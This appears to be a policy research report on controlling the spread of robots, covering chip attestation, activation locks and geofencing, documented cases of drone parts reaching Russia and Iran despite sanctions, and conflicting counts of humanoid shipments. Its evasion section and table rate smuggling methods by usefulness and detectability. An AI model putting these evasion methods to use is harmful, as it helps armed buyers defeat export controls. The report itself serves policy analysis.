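### Keys, updates and parts lists

Attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running. At start-up the chip computes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs it with its secret key, and the manufacturer compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. For robots, the weakness is that the proof covers only the computer, so an owner could leave the approved computer running on a desk and put another one in the robot.

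Replacing the computer is cheap, because most of a robot's cost is in its joints. To make a swap expensive, the manufacturer would have to put a cryptographic key in each joint's driver board, so that the joints accepted commands only from the original computer. Phone makers already pair some parts this way. The owner of 1,000 basic G1s would then have to replace or break into 23,000 driver boards, which a small group would struggle to do but a state with an electronics industry could manage.

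*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that AI chips should aim to be tamper-evident, meaning that they show when someone has interfered with them, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. This approach suits robots too. A seal over each driver board wouldn't stop a determined engineer, but it would let an inspector see in minutes that someone had opened the joint. The seals still require an inspector to examine the robot in person.

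Signed updates are easier to introduce. The robot installs new software only if the file carries the manufacturer's digital signature, which blocks altered versions as long as the owner can't replace the robot's computer. The manufacturer could also refuse updates to robots that have gone missing. An owner who never connects the robot can keep using the old software, but would lose more by doing so if robot software improved quickly.

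A component-level bill of materials lists every part in a machine, down to individual chips, and each part's maker. Bethel and colleagues want robot makers to provide such lists in machine-readable form, along with signed updates and attestation, mainly to keep malicious parts out of American robots. If the lists included serial numbers, they would also help investigators trace a captured robot to the shipment it came from. They don't record where a robot is or what it does.

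Certification is a further problem for all these tools. Bethel and colleagues find that there is no established way to certify that a robot component is safe and secure, and that methods for taking a component apart to look for hidden malicious functions are still immature. A government that ordered manufacturers to fit a lock would therefore have trouble proving to a buyer that the lock did only what the manufacturer claimed.

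### Locks and geofences

An activation lock keeps a machine from working until the manufacturer approves it. The simplest kind checks only once, when the owner first switches the machine on, so it does nothing about later resale. A better kind issues a permit that expires. A robot with a 30-day permit could work offline for most of a month, but a stolen or illegally bought one would stop working when its permit ran out.

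Ansari describes a more precise proposal for AI chips, in which small security blocks hold a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation. The technology still needs research. One estimate is that chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely. A robot needs only a cruder version, such as a counter in the joints that tracks operating hours.

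Farm machinery shows that remote locks can work. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Press reports said some of the machines reached Chechnya, where the thieves found them remotely locked. The thieves could still sell them for parts.

Drone makers have tried to control where their products work. Geofencing software compares a machine's satellite position with a stored map and prevents it from operating in forbidden areas. The Chinese company DJI, which dominates the market for small drones, used it for years around airports. In 2017, when Islamic State was using cheap drones as weapons, DJI also blocked flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria. Other companies sold software and hardware that removed DJI's limits, and users could also block the satellite signal. In January 2025 DJI replaced compulsory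 geofencing in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

DJI's drones broadcast their own position and the pilot's, and DJI sold receivers for this signal to police and airports. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian officials complained that Russian forces were using such receivers to find Ukrainian pilots. DJI at first said the signal was encrypted and later conceded that it wasn't. Pilots on both sides had good reason to turn the signal off, and modified software let them.

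Geofencing would probably work worse on the ground. Satellite signals are weak inside buildings and absent in tunnels, where many inspection robots work, so a robot that stopped whenever it lost the signal would be useless to many honest customers. Geofencing also can't distinguish good uses from bad ones in the same place. For example, police might use a robot dog to search a station for a bomb and later to clear demonstrators from the square outside.

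### A remote lock is also a way in

If a manufacturer can disable a robot remotely, so can anyone who steals the manufacturer's keys, breaks into its servers or can legally order it to. Some legged robots have already proved vulnerable to outside control. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access service. Later that year they published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several newer Unitree models, including the G1, that let a nearby attacker take control of a robot and use it to attack other robots.

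The United States barred new foreign robots partly because it feared that someone could commandeer them. A rule requiring every exported robot to accept commands from abroad would give other countries the same reason to refuse American ones. Bethel and colleagues propose letting American laboratories import foreign research robots if, among other conditions, the robots stay off outside networks. A robot isolated this way could not report its location or renew a permit online.

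Expiring permits can reduce the risk if the owner fetches each permit as a signed file and loads it by hand, because the robot then never needs to accept a command from outside. An attacker who seized the permit server could not steer the robots, but the robots would stop working when their permits ran out. That shutdown may still be too dangerous for a fire service or a power station.

Armies and police forces have the strongest objection to locks, since a foreign government could order the manufacturer to withhold the robots' permits during a crisis. They would probably refuse to buy locked robots, or pay engineers to remove the locks. A private builder that makes its own robots would leave the locks out. Locks are therefore more promising against thieves, dishonest resellers and small armed groups than against a government preparing to use robots for coercion.

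## How have drone and robot parts got past the controls?

Most of what outsiders know about evasion comes from drones that Russia has fired at Ukraine. Investigators take a wreck apart, read the markings on its components, ask the manufacturers who they sold them to, and look for the buyers in customs and company records. They find only parts that arrived, so they can't tell how many shipments the controls prevented. They also need wrecks, and they have had far fewer ground robots than drones to take apart.

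### An importer with a clean record

The Orlan-10 is a Russian reconnaissance drone that finds targets for artillery. Byrne, Watling and colleagues (2022) traced its foreign parts in *The Orlan Complex*, an investigation by RUSI, a London defence institute, with journalists from Reuters and the Russian outlet iStories. The drone's manufacturer, the Special Technology Centre in St Petersburg, has been under American sanctions since December 2016. It depends heavily on foreign chips, satellite receivers and pressure sensors but doesn't appear to import any of them itself.

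STC's bank records show payments of tens of millions of dollars to SMT-iLogic, a local company that was on no sanctions list. Two of STC's shareholders had helped to found SMT-iLogic. Their names disappeared from its official records in August 2017, but another SMT-iLogic shareholder kept appearing as an inventor on STC's patents, one of which described a method tested with an Orlan-10. SMT-iLogic's office was also in the same building as a former STC subsidiary's.

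A foreign supplier that checked SMT-iLogic's name against the official lists would have found no match. The American affiliates rule, now suspended, probably wouldn't have applied either, because it is based on shares held by listed parties, and the scientists who connected the two companies no longer held any on paper. The researchers found the connection by combining bank payments, shipment data, patents and company filings, which a licensing officer would rarely see together.

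One of SMT-iLogic's suppliers was in Florida. American prosecutors charged Igor Kazhdan, a Russian-American who did business as Alex Stanton, with buying hundreds of controlled items from American manufacturers and sending them to Russia without a licence. According to trade records, one of his companies shipped more than 1,300 small computer modules to SMT-iLogic and a second St Petersburg importer between October 2020 and February 2022. The researchers had found the same module in a captured Orlan-10. Buying inside the United States avoided one check, because a domestic sale needs no export licence and the seller has little reason to ask for an end-user certificate.

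After the invasion, SMT-iLogic turned to suppliers in Hong Kong. The largest in 2022 was Asia Pacific Links, which provided 25 per cent of its imports. The company, owned by a Russian national, sent over $9 million of components to SMT-iLogic and the other importer after February 2022. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the importer also received more than 190 shipments from about 20 German firms between February and September 2022. In July 2024 a Stuttgart court sentenced a German-Russian businessman to six years and nine months in prison for supplying electronic parts of types used in the Orlan-10.

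The timing of the imports is the most interesting finding for early warning. Byrne and colleagues report that the two importers' purchases closely followed the Russian military buildup on Ukraine's border before the invasion. They saw this months later, when they already knew which two companies to look at. Companies that only expected new sanctions would also have stocked up, so the pattern might have been ambiguous at the time.

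### Engines declared as cooling units

The Garpiya-A1 is a long-range attack drone that the state-owned company IEMZ Kupol makes in Izhevsk. Its engine, the L550E, comes from Xiamen Limbach, a Chinese manufacturer that the United States and the EU put under sanctions in October 2024. Reuters' *Chinese engines, shipped as ‘cooling units’, power Russian drones used in Ukraine* (2025) reports that an unsanctioned Beijing trading company then began supplying the same engine. It shipped the engines to one Russian company, which passed them to another, which delivered them to Kupol.

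Kupol's contract with the last of these companies specified that the shipping documents would call the engines cooling units because of their sensitivity. Three European security officials told Reuters that this let the engines leave China without alerting the authorities there. Buying through a new trading company also let Kupol get around the sanctions lists. Journalists uncovered both methods when they obtained Kupol's contracts, invoices and letters.

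China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of any exports of parts for the Garpiya. The case doesn't settle whether Beijing tolerates this trade, as some people suspect. But the false label suggests that somebody took China's licence requirement for drone engines seriously, because the seller wouldn't have needed to mislabel the engines if they had expected Chinese customs to let them through.

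The sanctions seem to have caused little delay. Kupol's contract with the defence ministry rose from 2,000 drones in 2024 to more than 6,000 in 2025, and the company had delivered more than 1,500 by April, about a quarter of the year's order. Kupol didn't have to redesign anything, because only the seller had changed. Output figures for the Garpiya are uncertain. OECD's *Russia deploys AI-enabled Garpiya-A1 kamikaze drone in Ukraine* (2024) reports a European intelligence estimate of over 2,500 drones between July 2023 and July 2024, which is hard to compare with contract totals for calendar years.

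### A sensor inside a servo drive

The Geran-2 is the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies into its target. In 2025 one landed in Ukraine without exploding, and military intelligence officers who took it apart found a rotary encoder from the Austrian company ams-OSRAM inside its servo drives. This is the case closest to robot parts, because every joint of a humanoid also needs an encoder.

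ams-OSRAM told journalists that it had delivered the sensor to a Hong Kong company in July 2024, and that the sensor then went to a Chinese company it regarded as the end user. ams-OSRAM's contracts prohibit military use. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond* considers two explanations. The Chinese company may have resold the sensor to Russia, or built it into a servo drive and sold that. The second is more likely, because leaked Russian customs records contain no ams-OSRAM products after early 2024.

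If the Chinese company installed the encoder in its own product, it could truthfully have named itself as the end user. An end-user certificate covers a part only as far as the factory that installs it, and nobody asks that factory's customers for another certificate. Investigators learned of the sensor only because a warhead failed to explode.

A Bosch spark plug took a similar route. Bosch made and sold it in China, where a Chinese manufacturer fitted it to an MD550 engine that went into the same drone. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* notes that this engine is almost identical to a German design. Bosch told Euronews that it has no business relations with Russia (*German-made components found in Russian drones despite EU sanctions*, 2026), and neither account contradicts this.

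Parts also travel separately, through wholesalers. Kyiv Post's *EU-Made Parts Found in Killer Russian Drones Despite Sanctions* reports that 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, made 672 shipments of sanctioned European-made components to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025, about 45 a month. There was no evidence that the European manufacturers had broken the sanctions. Journalists from the Kyiv Independent once tried to order American and European chips on behalf of a Russian arms manufacturer and received many offers.

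Banks also check payments against sanctions lists, which might have stopped some of this trade. NORDSINT's *Gone fishing* (2026), an investigation with the Russian outlet The Insider, describes how Chinese sellers of drone parts avoid these checks. Buyers pay in roubles or yuan through Russia's VTB Bank, so the money never passes through the SWIFT messaging network or a Western bank. The investigators wrote to manufacturers undercover and say the replies prove that some were willing to supply Russia's arms industry.

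Many of the parts are too new to be pre-war stock. As early as 2023, Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, said that many components in Russian-made Shaheds dated from after the invasion, according to *Russia Is Replicating Iranian Drones and Using Them to Attack Ukraine*. Some parts now reach Ukraine within months of being made. The Kyiv Independent reported that a new jet-powered model, the Geran-5, recovered by Ukraine in January 2026, contained an American timing chip made about four months earlier, in September 2025. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that a Geran-4 shot down near Kyiv held American chips dated March 2026.

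Counts of foreign parts are a poor measure of how well the controls work. Ukrainian intelligence reported 294 foreign parts in a Geran-2 from the factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, and 112 in one from Kupol. Kupol relies more on Chinese-made assemblies, so its total may be lower because it buys larger pieces with Western parts already inside. News outlets that worked on the same investigation also report the counts differently. The Brussels Times' *Belgian and European tech uncovered in Russian drones* gives 112 as the number of European components out of 687, while the Kyiv Independent gives it as the number of all foreign parts in Kupol's drone. One outlet may have misread the files.

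### Motion sensors for Iran

The motion-sensor case with the most detailed public evidence went to trial in Boston in 2026. Mahdi Sadeghi was an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices and had co-founded a company that made wearable fitness sensors. Mohammad Abedini ran an Iranian company that made navigation systems for drones and missiles. According to prosecutors, Abedini set up a Swiss company called Illumove, and Analog Devices agreed, on Sadeghi's recommendation, to work with it on a product for evaluating Analog Devices chips. Accelerometers, gyroscopes and inertial measurement units went to Switzerland under this arrangement and then to Iran.

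Analog Devices didn't know where its parts were going, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. A check on Illumove would have found a Swiss company with an engineering project and a recommendation from one of Analog Devices' own employees. The defence argued that Illumove was a genuine motion-tracking company and that all its dealings were open. The jury found Sadeghi guilty on three counts and not guilty on two (Raymond, 2026, *Iranian-born engineer convicted in US of exporting technology to Iran*).

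Sadeghi began helping Abedini obtain American components in about 2016. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Convicted of Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran* describes how analysts traced the navigation system in the wreckage to Abedini's company. Prosecutors charged both men in December 2024, and Abedini is still a fugitive.

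Walking robots use the same kinds of sensor, so a robotics start-up would be at least as believable a customer as a motion-tracking company. Honest and dishonest start-ups would also be hard to tell apart, because both would order a few samples first and larger quantities later.

### An armed robot dog, and robots built from ordinary parts

At a Russian arms fair in August 2022, exhibitors showed a four-legged robot called the M-81, draped in black cloth with an anti-tank rocket launcher on its back. Observers recognised it at once as a Unitree robot. The Moscow Times' *Russian RPG-armed robot dog revealed to be Chinese home bot* (2022) reports that its frame and sensor positions matched those of the Go1, which Unitree sold on its website for $2,700. Unitree said it doesn't sell its robots for military use, according to Packet Storm's *Russian military uses Chinese drones and bots in combat,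 over manufacturers' protests*.

The M-81 was more a publicity stunt than a weapon. The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog* says the machine could not shoot, walked only in fine weather and ran for at most a couple of hours on a charge. Whoever bought the Go1 it was made from probably did not have to evade any controls, since a small consumer robot needed no licence and will probably need none under China's new rules. The robot was converted after the sale, and outsiders learned of it because the new owners displayed it.

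Russia also builds its useful ground robots mostly from parts bought legally. StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, found that private companies now make the most common models, and that several dozen to several hundred of each have reached the front. The parts come largely from the same Chinese suppliers as drone parts, because both use electric motors, batteries, controllers and cameras. According to import data cited in Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*, one manufacturer bought motors from a Chinese company, another bought ball screws from a firm in Qingdao, and a third bought relays and speed reducers.

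Those companies could buy openly because most governments had not noticed them. As of March 2026, 10 of the 20 Russian manufacturers in the study were under American sanctions and three were under European ones. The sanctioned manufacturers were mainly old state arms plants. The companies that make the Kuryer, Varan, Omich and other robots with confirmed combat use were not under sanctions anywhere.

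Governments therefore face a trade-off between restricting a robot industry and watching it. StateWatch could match each importer with its supplier because neither was hiding. If sanctions make these companies buy through front companies, as STC did, their purchases will become slower and more expensive, but also harder to see. A government that mainly wants early warning may prefer to leave some buyers off the lists for a time, though it would then have to explain why it let them buy.

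There seems to be no public case of smuggled robot joints comparable to these, but that is only weak evidence that nobody diverts them. Until December 2026 no major control list covered ordinary robot joints, so buyers had no reason to hide purchases and investigators had no offence to look for.

### Third countries and machines in pieces

Goods often go first to a country that doesn't apply the sanctions, then continue under new papers. Yurchenko and Bodrero (2026), in *EU Citizen's Company Sent Sanctioned Equipment to Russian Defense Firms*, found in trade data that a Turkish company delivered more than $5 million of European metalworking machinery in 2023 and 2024 to two Russian plants with ties to the state arms group Rostec. The company's European co-owner denies the deliveries. The machines' first sale, to Turkey, was allowed, but an inspection there could have exposed the scheme.

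Most of the sanctioned components in the Russian records come from China, including Hong Kong. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Kyrgyzstan, Thailand and India account for only a small portion. The EU can restrict exports to third countries that refuse to act against evasion. Alex Prezanti, a sanctions lawyer quoted by the Kyiv Independent, thinks the EU might do this to a country like Kyrgyzstan but not to China, because that would be close to a trade war.

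Prosecutors can reach some of the people involved, usually long afterwards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Iranian national pleads guilty* (2026) describes a man whom Panama arrested and extradited for a scheme to send military-related technology to Iran through China. Ryan's *Avionics Exec Sentenced In Russia Export Case* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an American court sentenced a Kansas avionics executive to 32 months in a Russian export case that also involved money laundering. Since January 2025, the Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of only $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News.

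Exporters can get around a rule on finished machines by shipping them in pieces. China's new robot rule addresses this by covering two-legged units that connect into a larger robot. Few cases have been documented, but Russia's drone programme is a loose parallel. Its first Shaheds arrived from Iran in August 2022 as complete drones, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, and Russia then set up its own production with imported parts. After that, a rule against exporting complete attack drones to Russia would have had little effect.

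Western controls cannot block the supply of parts for a machine that has no Western parts. Ukrainian intelligence says it has found a small delta-winged decoy drone made entirely of Chinese components. TWZ's *New Russian Drone Made Completely Of Chinese Components* reports that it may also carry a warhead of up to 15 kilograms. Only China could control the supply of parts for such a drone, and the same is nearly true of a cheap humanoid like the G1.

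### What the controls cost Russia

In 2023 the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan began to publish the Common High Priority List, which gives customs codes for the goods that Russia most needs for its weapons. The February 2024 version has 50 codes in four tiers. The first tier has four codes for integrated circuits. The second covers radio and navigation equipment and some basic electronic parts. The third covers transistors, connectors, cameras, bearings and navigation instruments, and the fourth covers machine tools and equipment for making and testing electronics.

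The list is meant to show exporters, banks and customs officers which sales to check more closely. It has no performance thresholds, so a chip for a washing machine and a chip for a missile can have the same code. When EU exporters sell these goods to buyers in most countries, their contracts must also forbid re-export to Russia, but this clause failed to bind the wholesalers in Hong Kong. The list covers bearings and the chips in many sensors, but it omits most robot parts, including electric motors, batteries, gears and ball screws. The motors, reducers and ball screws that Russian ground-robot makers import from China are therefore all outside it.

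Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics used an earlier version of the list to estimate that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of the listed goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent less than before the invasion. Imports had fallen much further in the spring of 2022 and then recovered as new suppliers appeared.

But import values hide changes in price. Economists at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, while prices of such goods sold to other countries rose by 9 per cent. A Russian importer with the same budget could buy only about half as much in 2024 as in 2021 (1 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 0.53). Estimates like this usually divide the declared value by the quantity, so part of the increase may be due to Russia buying better goods. Exporters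 can also misstate values. Even so, a gap this large is the best evidence that controls cost Russia money.

Prices also rise for other reasons. The fibre-optic cable that armies use to steer drones became much more expensive as both sides bought it in large quantities, according to NORDSINT, and its Chinese sellers had shown they were willing to supply Russia.

Delay is harder to measure. Byrne and colleagues estimate that Russian certification takes three months each time a manufacturer changes a component in a missile or aircraft, not counting the time needed to find and fit a substitute. At that rate, certification would delay STC by three months if it changed ten parts in one redesign, and by two and a half years if it changed them one after another. The estimate dates from 2022 and concerns a reusable reconnaissance drone. Russia may accept less testing for a drone meant to be destroyed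 on its first flight.

UNITED24 Media's *Western-made parts in Russian drones* compared a drone from 2026 with one recovered in Kyiv in February 2025 and found that Chinese parts had replaced some of the simpler Western ones. The Ukrainian outlet reads this as a partial success for sanctions, but the change may also reflect the lower price of Chinese parts. The switch makes Russia's supply harder for Western governments to restrict.

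None of this has kept Russia from building more drones. The Ukrainian Air Force estimates that Russia was building 3,000 Geran drones a month by the end of 2025. Russia launched 6,462 Shahed-type drones in March 2026, according to a count by the Institute for Science and International Security that Euronews cites. The average of 208 a day was a record, slightly above the 203 a day of July 2025. Without controls, Russia might have built even more or spent the savings on other weapons, but no one can observe this directly.

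The controls seem to have raised Russia's production costs by an amount it could afford. They might hold back an armed group or a small company, which has less money, much more than a state at war. The controls also produced evidence. SMT-iLogic stood out because a sanctioned company paid it millions, and the Garpiya engines became a story because someone had written down an instruction to call them something else. If both purchases had been legal, they would have looked like ordinary imports.

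### What carries over to robots

AI chips are a useful comparison because smugglers have strong incentives to move them. In October 2026 American officers arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of AI servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). A server with eight AI chips costs around $300,000 and weighs about 130 kilograms, so $300 million of servers weighs about 130 tonnes. The same money would buy roughly 24,500 basic G1 humanoids at 85,000 yuan each, which would weigh about 860 tonnes. Whole robots are therefore harder to hide for a given value, and a customs officer with an X-ray machine can easily recognise them.

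The advantage disappears when the robots are shipped as parts. A motor with a gear attached looks like a component for a factory machine, and its weight and price are ordinary. Encoders and driver boards are even smaller. But the buyer then needs a workshop, people who can assemble and calibrate the joints, and software that makes the robot walk.

The table rates how well each method would work for secretly gathering robots and describes the trace it would leave before anyone used them.

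| Method | Usefulness for robots and their parts | Trace before first use |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | High for both | Payments, shared addresses and staff, sudden growth in one new importer |
| False description of goods | Low for whole robots, high for joints | Weight and value that don't fit the description; documents from insiders |
| Part inside a larger assembly | High for encoders, chips and sensors | Almost none until someone opens the assembly |
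| Re-export through a third country | High for both, if the country has some robot industry | Imports there that exceed local demand |
| Whole robots shipped as parts | Fairly high, with a workshop to assemble them | Joints, boards and batteries arriving in matching quantities |
| False end-user certificate | Seldom necessary, because most robots need no licence | A signature or address that fails a check |
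| Conversion after an honest sale | Very high | Only the buyer's identity and the size of the order |

The traces in the last column are weaker than those used to solve the drone cases. Investigators identified the Austrian encoder, the Bosch spark plug and the Iranian navigation system from wreckage, which they got only after Russia or an Iranian-backed militia had attacked someone. A robot force in storage leaves no wreckage, so investigators would have to work from customs and bank records and documents from people inside the companies, as these existed before the wreckage in the Orlan and Garpiya cases.

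Even if a part is found before it is built into a weapon, it might not be clear which weapon it was meant for. Conflict Armament Research's *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022) examined components shared by a Russian helicopter, cruise missiles and drones. A buyer of such components could be supplying any of these programmes. Robot parts, especially small motors, have an even wider range of legitimate uses.

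A shipment's destination can help show what the parts are for. The Insider found large shipments of jam-resistant satellite antennas going from China to Yelabuga, the town next to the Alabuga drone factory. These antennas have few civilian uses, and the factory is the obvious local customer. Robot joints delivered near a barracks, or to an address with no factory, would be similarly informative, but joints delivered to a car plant would not.

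As factories automate, there may be fewer insiders who could leak evidence of evasion. The Garpiya story depended on contracts, letters and invoices handled by clerks and middlemen in two countries, some of whom could have given them to journalists or intelligence officers. In the buildup that Forethought describes, AI systems do the purchasing and paperwork, so the people most likely to notice a false label on a crate would be employees of outside suppliers.

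## How many robots are being made and ordered, and how can outsiders tell?

Estimates of humanoid shipments worldwide range from about 13,000 to 18,000 for 2025, and makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. The 2026 figure is from Counterpoint, a market research firm, and appears in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026), which puts third-quarter shipments at over 16,000. Robot dogs outsell humanoids, and Ukraine orders military ground robots by the tens of thousands. Most of these numbers rely on what companies choose to disclose, so a company that builds robots only for its own use could be missing from all of them.

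### Humanoids in 2025

The research firm Omdia raised its count of humanoid robots shipped in 2025. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports the January count of about 13,000, including 5,168 from the Shanghai company AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTech. By June, according to Fortune (2026), Omdia had increased Unitree's figure to more than 5,000. *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (Chan, 2026), published in late July, gives Omdia's total as around 15,000.

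According to its own filing, Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025, so Omdia's January estimate was 24 per cent too low for one of the two largest makers. Unitree had no reason to hide its sales, since it was about to offer shares to the public. The 1,311 robots that Omdia missed account for most of the rise from 13,000 to 15,000.

Other counts are higher still. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts installations rather than shipments. A Chinese report from March 2026 put China's shipments at about 14,400, or 84.7 per cent of the world total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide. The research firm IDC counted nearly 18,000.

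| Count for 2025 | Humanoids worldwide | Unitree's share, if it shipped 5,511 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia, July version | about 15,000 | 37% |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | 34% |
| Chinese report of March 2026 | about 17,000 | 32% |
| IDC | nearly 18,000 | 31% |

Bethel and colleagues write that Unitree's 5,500 humanoids were "over a quarter of the global market". That is true on every count in the table, since all the totals are below 22,000, but it's an odd way to describe a share of about a third. Their source may have used a wider definition of a humanoid or rounded down.

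Counts depend on the definition of a humanoid because some makers sell robots with a human-like upper body on a wheeled base. Unitree excludes these from its count of 5,500. Counterpoint's figures for 2026 seem to include them, since they cover AgiBot's wheeled G series.

Estimates also differ on how many humanoids come from outside China. If Chinese makers shipped 84.7 per cent of 17,000 humanoids, everyone else shipped about 2,600. IDC (2026) puts the Chinese share at 95 per cent, which would leave about 900. The lower number fits better with Omdia's finding that American makers such as Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most.

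### Humanoids in 2026

The counts for the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 worldwide | about 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide | over 8,600 | not given |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | over 30,000 from Chinese makers | not given | not given |
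| National industry group headed by Zhang Feng (China) | over 40,000 from Chinese makers | not given | not given |

The first row comes from GDN Online (2026), and the second from Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports IDC's count, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the alliance's. The highest count is in 廖 (2026), *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, which warns that Zhang's report did not disclose its counting method.

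The two Chinese industry bodies are probably using a broader definition. If Chinese makers shipped 40,000 humanoids and AgiBot and Unitree shipped 16,700 of them, other companies must have shipped about 23,000. But Counterpoint estimates that the next three largest makers, Galbot, UBTech and Leju, shipped only about 1,100, 1,000 and 650. Reaching 23,000 would take dozens of sizeable makers that no research firm had noticed.

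The lower counts aren't independent of the companies either. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) quotes AgiBot as saying it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the half year, a figure AgiBot attributes to Counterpoint. If Counterpoint got the figure from AgiBot, they are not separate sources.

Unitree's accounts allow a better check. In 2025 the company earned 868 million yuan from the 5,215 humanoids it booked as sold, or about 166,000 yuan each. At that price, the 7,000 humanoids in Counterpoint's count would have brought in about 1,165 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Unitree's total revenue for that period, including robot dogs and parts, was only 1,152 million. Either its average humanoid price fell sharply or it had not yet booked many of those shipments as sales. The average price probably did fall, since cheaper models were spreading,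 but an estimate of output based on revenue and the previous year's price would have been far off.

Two different figures for China's share of humanoid robot shipments come from the same IDC data. Gasgoo reports 77.9 per cent, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives 95 per cent. The first is probably the share of robots that went to customers in China, and the second the share that Chinese companies made.

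Shipments are still speeding up. Counterpoint forecast in August that makers would ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and if fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, the year's total would be about 54,000.

### Robot dogs and military ground robots

Counterpoint estimates nearly 35,000 four-legged robots for the first half of 2026, most of them Chinese, which is well above any of the research firms' counts of humanoids. Unitree is the only large maker that has published detailed sales. It sold 33,294 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), and the revenue in its prospectus implies an average price of about 31,000 yuan. At that price, its 2025 revenue from four-legged robots corresponds to about 22,000 robots, or more if prices fell during the period.

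The large industrial machines sell in much smaller numbers. DEEP Robotics sold 681 of its X series in 2025, and Boston Dynamics says a little over 2,000 of its Spot robots are in use worldwide.

Ukraine is the largest known producer of military ground robots. Its Defence Ministry planned to supply 15,000 to the front in 2025, and in spring 2026 it said it would contract for 25,000 in the first half of the year. These are plans, and the number of robots working at any one time is probably far smaller. The 31,398 missions in October 2026 would have required about 3,100 robots if each ran ten missions that month, or about 1,050 if each ran thirty.

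Russia's output is harder to judge. StateWatch's estimates for the common models suggest a total in the low thousands at most, fewer than Ukraine says it hit in 2026.

### Announced capacity

Capacity is the number of robots a factory could make in a year if it ran at full output. Companies announce it to impress investors and customers, often before building the production line.

| Maker | Announced capacity or target | Reported output |
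|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 1 million a year, as a long-term goal for its Fremont line | A few hundred or fewer in 2025 |
| Figure | 12,000 a year from its first production line | A few hundred or fewer in 2025 |
| UBTech | More than 6,000 a year by the end of 2025 | 1,079 sold in 2025; about 1,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 |
| Foundation | 50,000 built by the end of 2027 | No published count |

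UBTech is the most informative case because it produces at scale. It shipped about 1,000 humanoids in half a year with capacity for at least 3,000, so it was using about a third of its capacity. IDC expected several Chinese makers to reach capacity in the tens of thousands during 2026. Spare capacity on that scale would let a maker multiply its output without building more.

AgiBot publishes a production figure, which is more useful. It had made 20,000 robots in total by September 2026. Its reported shipments for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to about 14,900. Shipments from earlier years and the summer of 2026, plus unsold stock, could plausibly account for the remaining 5,100 or so.

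### Who buys robots?

Entertainment, research and collecting data to train robots accounted for more than 60 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Guiding and serving customers accounted for about 19 per cent, manufacturing 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent. More than 300 AgiBot robots work at one theme park in southern China, and another 100 guide shoppers in stores of the British supermarket chain ASDA.

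According to Bethel and colleagues, 74 per cent of Unitree's humanoids go to universities, research institutions and individual developers, and 9 per cent go to industry.

None of these categories is for armies or police, so their purchases would be hidden within them. The Chinese army's research universities would count as universities. A police force that uses a robot to direct crowds might count under service and guidance. Many entertainment robots in China belong to rental companies, so the buyer isn't the user.

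Unitree's prospectus shows how little a company may have to disclose about its customers. Its largest customer in 2025 is listed as "overseas customer N" in Europe, which spent 52.9 million yuan, enough for about 620 basic G1 humanoids at list price. The customer is probably a distributor, but investors can't confirm this. The five largest customers together provided only 12 per cent of revenue, so Unitree doesn't depend on any one buyer.

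### Orders by armies, police and border forces

The largest known government orders are for wheeled and tracked machines.

| Buyer | What it ordered or planned to order | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's Defence Ministry | Ground robots, mainly for supply | 25,000 planned for the first half of 2026 |
| US Army | Small tracked robots that a soldier can carry, from a 2019 programme | More than 3,000 planned |
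| US Army | Wheeled carriers for infantry equipment, from General Dynamics | 624 ordered in 2019; up to 2,195 of a later version planned |
| Netherlands, for Ukraine | Tracked THeMIS vehicles from the Estonian company Milrem | More than 150 |
| Border crossings at Fangchenggang, China | UBTech humanoids | 264 million yuan; perhaps 350 robots |
| New York police | Spot robot dogs | 2 |

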